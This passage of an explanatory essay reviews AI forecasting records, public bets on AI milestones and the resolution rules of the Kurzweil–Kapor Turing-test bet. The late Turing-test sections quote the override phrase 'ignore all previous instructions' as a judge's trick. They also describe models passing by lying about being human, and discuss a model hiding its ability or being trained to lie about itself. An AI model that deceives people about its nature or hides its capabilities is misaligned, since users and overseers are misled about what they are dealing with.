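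The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge skill reliably. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

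Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. They predicted faster progress on benchmarks, which did not help in a year when the median forecast was already about right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion. In her review on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, she points out that people usually say AI forecasts do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

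### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting monthly forecasts from a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describes the project. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken some of the forecasts.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10% probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026, about a year after the survey, and carried 3.3 bits of surprise for someone who had said 10%. By then AI had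 also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as officially stated, although Scientific American reports that many experts had a harder version in mind.

The panelists had also written down their reasons. The more skeptical ones argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond current AI. Others thought 2027 was almost impossible because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Someone who gave 2% because of the waiting period may not have been surprised by the mathematics at all, but a reader couldn't tell that from the number alone.

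The difficulty of a forecasting question is also hard to judge beforehand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said that the Millennium question had not felt harder than the others, but that only the accuracy of people's answers would show whether it was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records a year-end forecast that AI exceeded less than three weeks after the survey opened. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. On 8 May, the evaluation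 group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published two predictions in each of five categories. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by 31 December and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those odds were right, four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should fall by the end of the year, for a total of five. She reviewed them on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

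| Category | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon, or something as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
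| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not yet, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, of high quality | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference, from scratch | Ambiguous |

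The olympiad result was the clearest. In 2025 AI systems won gold without solving the hardest problem, and in July 2026 several got full marks. The Pokémon result was also fairly clear. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May after months of play, and a newer model, Fable, finished another in June in about 50 hours.

By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. When Cotra announced that her prediction about the mathematics paper had failed, several people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and called the prediction "beaten in spirit". The two AI models she used to help with the scoring disagreed about the birthday party. Fable answered that an AI had probably organized one somewhere without anyone documenting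 it. OpenAI's Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her conclusion depends heavily on the doubtful cases. Mid-August is about 62% of the way through the year, so at a steady pace about three of the five expected successes should have come by then. Only two clearly had. Counting the visual novel makes three, which is on schedule. Counting the birthday party and the mathematics paper as well makes five, the total expected for the whole year, four and a half months early. Those five would split four to one between the easier and harder tasks, as her odds implied.

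The same choice affects her Brier score. If the strict count of two had stood until the end of December, she would have scored 0.22, not much better than someone who said 50% to everything. The generous count would give 0.16, the score a perfectly calibrated person should expect from forecasts of 80% and 20%. Neither score is final because the deadline is 31 December and Cotra expected at least the four-minute video to arrive in time.

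The standard for one task, playing Slay the Spire 2, also changed slightly between the two posts. In January it was "a top player", and in August it was a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is presumably easier to match. The change didn't affect the result, because the AI agents were well short of both standards.

### A scorecard for a skeptic

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the longest-running public records of forecasts in the field. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought the predictions were very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he says they have held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

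Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He also predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028. By mid-2026 he had not seen a robot reliably do even one of these tasks. He expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. That won't happen, because one of the two companies has paused its program and the other is still building new vehicles.

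Most of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than" a given date, so they can fail only if something happens too soon. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robots arrive in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so readers cannot calculate his surprise or compare his record with Cotra's. His dates were open to dispute, since companies were promising many of these things much sooner, but a forecaster who wanted to look right could pick dates that hardly anyone would dispute.

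His record on language models is mixed. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But they are a product of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published in the middle of the year, settles seven more of Brooks's predictions before their dates. It also explains his "hemming and hawing" category, for technology that looks like what he said would take longer but isn't what its makers promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, because remote staff can step in to help them. Brooks could use the category to excuse a failed prediction. But he agreed to count services with remote help when judging his prediction that driverless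 taxis would come to 50 US cities no earlier than 2028. This makes the prediction easier to prove wrong, though he still expects it to be right.

### Who and what the records leave out

Everyone in these records had agreed to make forecasts. AI Digest found most of its respondents through social media and its own newsletter, so they were already following AI closely. The person who called the MATH benchmark pointless gave no number to score, so the records can show only that other informed people were surprised.

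A group's median can also misrepresent what its members thought. On the Millennium problems, a quarter of the experts gave AI a 3% chance or less by 2027, which means at least 5.1 bits of surprise, while a tenth gave 44.5% or more, which means at most 1.2 bits. It would be wrong to say that "the experts" expected the event or that they didn't. In LEAP's forecasts of how much US electricity AI will use in 2040, disagreement between people accounted for 46% of the total variation, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

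Averages can hide changes of mind too. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts on the panel raised their average estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimates by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by as much.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Cotra notes that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The same is true of benchmark problems, which come with a clear goal and a quick way to check the answer. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose research problems are much tidier than work on a real system with millions of lines of code. A record made up mostly of such questions could show forecasters repeatedly underestimating AI even if they were right about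 everything harder to measure.

Some of the most important questions will have no answer for decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe about such risks, because among participants in the 2022 tournament, that accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

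## What have public bets on AI milestones settled?

A bet gives a forecaster an opponent who will check the result because there is money to collect. The two of them also have to agree beforehand on terms, a judge and an end date. Without a bet, a wrong forecast may go unchecked. Published plans in medicine often fail to restrain researchers because nobody has the job of checking them.

In 2012 the economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". He was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver. The *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, had rebuked him for challenging a television host to bet $1,000 on that year's presidential election. Tabarrok argued that betting costs people more when they don't believe what they say, so willingness to bet is evidence of sincerity.

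### What the odds reveal

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Writing p for the chance that AI manages eight, Brundage can expect to gain:

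p × $2,000 − (1 − p) × $20,000

Brundage's expected gain is zero when p is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, so he should have taken the bet only if he thought AI was at least that likely to succeed. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Anyone who believed that figure would have expected to lose about $16,300 by taking his side.

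The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes. He would expect to gain from the bet if he thought AI had less than a 91% chance of managing eight tasks, so he could have accepted it while thinking AI would probably succeed. He and Brundage added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Accepted odds only set a limit on each bettor's estimate. In an online discussion, *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%*, one participant points out that if Bob thinks the chance is 40%, both should be willing to bet at any odds that imply a probability between 21% and 39%.

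Marcus and Brundage have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only gets to choose where the whole $22,000 goes. If both would have given the money away anyway, the break-even point is still 91%, but losing costs less. For example, if Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing would cost him the equivalent of $10,000.

The ten tasks fall into three levels of difficulty:

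| Who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description |
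| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, with little or no human involvement. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out that AI doing the other seven perfectly would not be enough for Brundage to win. The commenter thought everyone agreed that AI had not yet done any of the three.

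On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. Marcus is one of the bettors, and the judges, whom both sides must approve, have broad discretion and may count differently. Under the terms, a task counts if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it, which favors Brundage. Words such as "reliably" favor Marcus, although a reader complained in a comment on the bet that Marcus and Brundage had not said how often a system must succeed, which leaves room for cherry-picking.

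The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eleven weeks after Marcus's count and might bear on two of the tasks. One is an unaided Nobel-caliber discovery, but the judges would have to interpret the terms loosely to count the proof, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and Alpöge guided the early part of the work. The other is translating proofs into computer-checkable code. Aaronson reports that Claude produced the proof in this form, which is indirect evidence on the task, but the agreed test is to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Marcus and Brundage adopted this easier version after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording, "arbitrary proofs".

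### Bets that have come due

| Bet | Made | What AI had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy against several AI researchers | 1968 | Beat Levy in a chess match within ten years | Levy won in 1978 |
| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky | By early 2022 | Reach gold standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky, who thought it likelier, won in July 2025 |
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu against two takers | April 2022 | Reach at least two of seven milestones by 2026 (one taker) or 2030 (the other) | Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu in December |
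| Scott Alexander against a reader called Vitor | June 2022 | Draw three of five described scenes correctly by June 2025 | Alexander won in 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan against Barnett | Early 2023 | Get A's on five of six of Caplan's economics exams by January 2029 | A market gave Caplan a 7% chance in early 2025 |
| Daniel Litt against Besiroglu | March 2025 | Write top-quality research papers in number theory by March 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

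At a conference in 1968, Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in a casual game. McCarthy predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and the two bet on it. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side until the stakes reached £1,250, more than Levy earned in a year. In August 1978 Levy played the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, and won by three and a half points to one and a half. He said afterwards that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. Another program, Deep Thought, beat him four games to none in 1989, so he would have lost the same bet with a 21-year deadline.

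Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave AI an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%, he too thought AI was about five times likelier to miss gold than to win it. AI did win gold, which favors his view over Christiano's by a factor of two. A miss would have favored Christiano's view by a factor of only 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). Their much larger disagreement was about whether AI would progress smoothly or in sudden jumps, and a factor of two does little to resolve it.

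Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, were answering a post which claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They offered to bet that no more than one of these events would happen in time:

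- AI scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam.
- A company trains a single model with hardware worth $1 billion, or with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the olympiad.
- A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably and at close to human speed.
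- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One person took the 2026 bet at even odds, with $500 on each side. Another took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against Barnett's $500. Barnett expected to lose the second bet but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even at those odds. By mid-2022, after MATH scores had jumped, he gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet.

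Barnett had not looked at the MATH problems before betting. When he did, he estimated that about 80% of them were "simple plug-and-chug problems". He also noticed that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a small, old model. He concluded mainly that the test was easy, "not that large language models turned out to be surprisingly good at math". People often say a test was easy after a machine passes it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether this is an insight or an excuse. Barnett's opponent challenged him to back up his conclusion with a second bet at the same odds, on a test closer to what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined, saying that he knew of no other good test and had been too careless the first time.

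Barnett paid early, in March 2023, before AI had met the terms of the bet. AI won gold at the olympiad in July 2025, and by then it had also passed 90% on MATH. In a comment quoted on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett says that his timelines were too long and that he had not noticed he would lose if existing trends continued. He moved his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047. One commenter thought he should now accept the three to seven years in the original post. Barnett replied that AI could do well on exams long before it changed the world, so the lost bet did not settle the disagreement that had prompted it.

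Alexander's bet began with a complaint that image models ignored the details of a request. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he quotes Vitor's view that solving this problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence. They agreed on five descriptions, including a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model had ten attempts at each description, and at least one had to be right in every detail. The loser would pay $100.

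After only three months Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected to this and to errors in the pictures, and he withdrew the claim. Alexander, who was betting on progress, had loosened the test, and the written terms helped to stop him. He claimed victory again in 2025, when a newer OpenAI model drew the scenes as described.

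Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a long record of winning public bets, made his bet after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams. Within about three months a newer model, GPT-4, got an A on another of his midterms. By early 2025 traders on Manifold thought Caplan very unlikely to win. Barnett took the optimistic side of Caplan's bet shortly before conceding, in March 2023, his own bet against rapid progress.

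### Litt's concession

Besiroglu changed sides too. By March 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI, and was betting against Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, on the side of rapid progress. He staked $250 against Litt's $750, so the bet favored Litt only if AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the terms. By March 2030 the best models would have to produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and for no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt himself would judge, and he said in the discussion below the terms that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. He also said the ability had to be repeatable, although a single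 feat such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis ought to be enough.

In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. He said that he had misjudged existing models as well as future ones, and that this showed more in "the mood of my comments than their content" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). A critic searching his old posts would have found mostly cautious sentences, whereas the bet recorded his outlook as a number.

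He conceded in early August. On August 1, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems, saying that mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each but did not say how many problems it had tried without success. If it spent about the same on each failure, it could have failed 49 times for every success and still stayed within Litt's limit of $100,000.

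In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said that AI had not yet produced an *Annals*-quality paper on its own but would very soon. He had been wrong about how fast AI would progress. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, whereas the models do excellent work in only "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They lack many skills that human mathematicians use, but make up for them with others in which they far exceed people.

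The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the example he had given, came three months later. It probably would not have strictly met the bet's terms, which allowed no detailed guidance, because Alpöge guided part of the work. Litt had already conceded, so nobody had to decide whether it did. He and Barnett both conceded when they could still have argued on technical grounds that they hadn't lost, which is roughly the opposite of moving the goalposts. But lost bets may overstate how common such behavior is, because people who dislike admitting mistakes are less likely to bet.

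### Offers that nobody took

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if AI could do three of five listed tasks. Four of the tasks later reappeared in the bet with Brundage, and the fifth was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) describe in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, but Musk did not reply.

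In April 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him $1 million against it, and writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered $1 million again. Marcus says that Musk answered neither offer. By Marcus's reckoning the prediction for 2025 failed, but Musk avoided a large loss because a bet works as the tax Tabarrok describes only on people who accept it.

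Musk may have believed what he said even though he turned down the 2022 offer. Alexander, in a passage collected on a wiki page called *Gary Marcus*, pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus thought Musk's side would probably win. If they were right, he turned down a good bet. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for someone so rich, and a sum that small gives him little reason to spend time on the terms.

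People also decline bets because they agree with the person offering. Marcus once offered to bet Alexander that he and a colleague would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he refused because he expected the same thing.

The offer from Barnett and Besiroglu had a related problem. They addressed it to people who thought there was a 30% chance of dangerous AI within a few years, but even odds are attractive only to someone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to win. Barnett answered that the milestones were much easier to reach than dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should have given the milestones a far higher one. One reader, who largely agreed with the original post, did not think that a 30% chance of dangerous AI implied a 70% chance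 of the milestones, and declined. Few people took the bet, and another reader saw this as a sign that the people it was aimed at did not really believe in short timelines. Since the offer turned out to favor the takers, the low uptake may only show that hardly anyone had studied the benchmarks closely.

### Objections to betting

The sums are usually small, such as $100 or $750, and bettors seem to worry more about their reputations. Barnett feared that people would use his bet to say he was "deeply wrong" and that his credibility would "blow up" if he lost. A public forecast with a clear probability also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk, without any money, so much of the value of a small bet must come from having an opponent and agreed terms.

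Long delays make even good bets unattractive. Someone who took Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 offer at three to one had to risk $3 to win $1. If the taker set the stake aside, even a certain win would return 33% over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. One commenter observed that an index fund would probably do better. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a series of two-year contracts instead, which would tie up less money at a time.

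Bets on catastrophe pose a further difficulty, because nobody can collect after the end of the world. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. For Yudkowsky, the bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that he never has to repay if he is right. But he would not have to repay an ordinary loan in that case either. If he could have borrowed the $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 instead of $200 if humanity survives to 2030.

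Readers of Barnett and Besiroglu proposed similar loans, and one asked why a person who expects doom would not get a cheaper loan elsewhere. A bank loan would give that person money to spend beforehand, but it would not create a public record of the belief. The betting arrangement also requires the lender to trust the borrower for thirteen years.

The settled bets are a biased sample. Levy is the only skeptic in the table above who has won, but someone who bets that AI will do something by a certain date can win as soon as it happens, while the skeptic usually has to wait for the deadline. Brundage could win at any time, but Marcus can't win before the end of 2027 unless Brundage concedes. The Metaculus question on another of Marcus's bets, about the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's driverless taxis, stays open until 31 December 2026 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young*,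 2025). When AI is advancing quickly, the early results will therefore come mostly from bets that skeptics lost. The bets offered to Musk would have corrected some of this imbalance if he had accepted them.

Some skeptics also avoid betting because they would be betting partly on the honesty of whoever reports the result. One commenter on Litt's bet agreed with him about the mathematics but was wary of putting money on it. The commenter thought that, with hundreds of billions of dollars available to companies that appear to make large advances, one of them might claim an autonomous result and hide the human help.

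Finally, a bettor can win by luck. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarce. He chose five metals, and the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in the price of $1,000 worth of them over ten years. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later applied the same terms to every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them, although many people had taken Simon's win as settling whether the world was running out of resources.

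Nobody can rerun the AI bets in this way, but it helps to look at how close each one was. Barnett conceded the 2026 bet almost three years before its deadline, and Litt conceded with more than three years to go, so a modest delay in AI progress would probably not have changed either result. The olympiad bet was much closer. Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024, and AI succeeded in 2025 at the last contest that counted. If AI had needed one more year, Christiano would have won with the same beliefs about AI.

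## Who decides whether a milestone has been reached?

Litt and Barnett conceded before anyone had to rule on their bets. Other losers may dispute the result, and most forecasts have no opponent who could concede. In those cases the result depends on the resolution criteria, which should specify what has to happen and by what date, what counts as evidence, and who judges it.

A precise rule is easy to apply, but an AI system may satisfy it without achieving what the rule's writer intended. Loosening the rule can keep it closer to that intention, but then people may disagree about whether a system has met it.

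Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, include both questions that a score can settle and questions that require judgment. One of their questions was whether an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, by the end of August 2026. Anyone can look up the score, but a model could reach 90% and still struggle with messier programming work. Another question is whether AI will be able to write a film script "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". This is closer to what most people care about, but two readers of the same script could disagree in good faith.

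They try to combine the two approaches when they ask whether hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, will be more or less solved by the end of 2028. One of several ways to reach a "yes" is for a leading company to show that its latest model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4, and they would accept the company's internal tests as proof. A company could therefore settle the question with a test it designed itself, even if users still came across invented facts.

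### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell it from the people. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

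Turing left most of the details open, so the bettors had to supply them. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of three people organizes the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each join it or name a representative, and those two choose a third member who holds a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses for them.
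2. The committee picks three judges, and three people to compete against the computer. The judges must not know the competitors, even by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
4. All the candidates try to seem human, and all of them may lie about their lives.
5. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
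6. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both the fifth and sixth steps before the end of 2029. A trial is one round of interviews, verdicts and rankings, and each test session contains at least three trials.

Kurzweil did not specify how many of the trials the computer has to pass. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes rank below two of the three people by chance. If a machine had a 50% chance of passing each of three independent trials, it would pass at least one of them 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5% of the time. The committee would have to decide how many passes are required, and two of its three members will represent people with opposite interests in the answer.

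Another rule, now outdated, requires the judges and competitors to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. Kurzweil was presumably trying to exclude cyborgs, but his examples of enhancement include using an external computer. Applied literally in 2029, the rule might exclude anyone who uses an AI model to help them think.

The bettors planned for such problems. They can change the general rules only if they both agree and a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". If either bettor is unavailable, the committee decides instead.

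### Why shorter tests don't count

People have claimed several times that a machine has passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced about 30% of its judges that it was human. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing, because the test had been much shorter and easier than the one in his bet with Kurzweil. Kurzweil had the most to gain from accepting the result, but he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of a conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

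The claims from 2025 were much stronger. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

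| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes for both conversations together; 15 in a later experiment | 2 hours with each candidate |
| Candidates | One person and one machine | Three people and one machine |
| Judges | Students and online workers | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Pass mark | Judges identify the person no more often than chance | Fool two of three judges, and rank at least level with two of three people |

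A judge in the bet would spend 96 times as long questioning the candidates. It isn't clear how much the extra time would help. In the 15-minute experiment, online workers acting as judges picked GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time. Online workers had picked Llama 65% of the time after five minutes, but chance could explain a drop of that size. Two hours with a single candidate is also very different from 15 minutes divided between two.

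The choice of judges could matter more. In the five-minute tests, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used a known trick, such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Expert judges would presumably use these methods more often, but judges who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest.

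Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms to contrast "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person and "aggressive probing" by an expert, and thinks today's models pass the first but fail the second. Kurzweil and Kapor let the committee choose judges using its "best judgment" and did not require them to be experts. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes longer tests with expert participants and strong incentives for judges to ask hard questions. Jones and Bergen also suggest trying experts, incentives and tests of an hour or more.

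A two-hour test with expert judges would settle the bet only if it were held under the bet's own procedure. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* will resolve to "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. Its traders have put his chances at 60%. Barnett (2020) posed the same question on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the forecast there has stood at 85%.

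### Too honest or too capable to pass

A model can fail a Turing test for reasons that have little to do with a lack of intelligence. The simplest is honesty, since a language model with no instructions would admit to being an AI, as Jones and Bergen point out. When GPT-4.5 was given some background information and told only to convince the judge that it was human, it still won only 36% of its games. It won 73% when the researchers also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones describes the test, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, as "a game about lying for the models".

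Judges can also identify a model as an AI because it knows too much. In the experiments, judges were especially accurate when they chose a candidate as the human because it didn't know something any AI should know. Bergen says the winning models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A model that answered every maths question correctly and instantly would do badly unless it hid its ability.

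Traders on *AGI When?*, a Manifold market that uses a demanding Turing test to date the arrival of AGI, have debated whether a machine should fail if judges recognized it only because it was obviously smarter than a person. One trader thought it should, since Kapor's argument for his side of the bet is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. The same trader wondered what "reliably" would mean, and whether the committee would want more evidence than the verdicts of three judges. The traders could not settle the matter themselves, because a committee will interpret the rules later.

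The bet's documents support both sides of that argument. Kapor wrote that the essence of the test is whether a computer can "successfully impersonate a human", while the clause on changing the rules refers to human-level intelligence. In 2002 these may have seemed like the same thing, but a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might now fail the test because it types "I'm an AI". Kurzweil could argue that such a result defeats Turing's intent and ask to change the rules, but Kapor would have to agree. Kurzweil may do better to choose a machine trained to lie about itself and make mistakes. Either bettor can call for a test session if he finds the money for it, and whoever calls it chooses the computer.

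### Panels, numbers and votes

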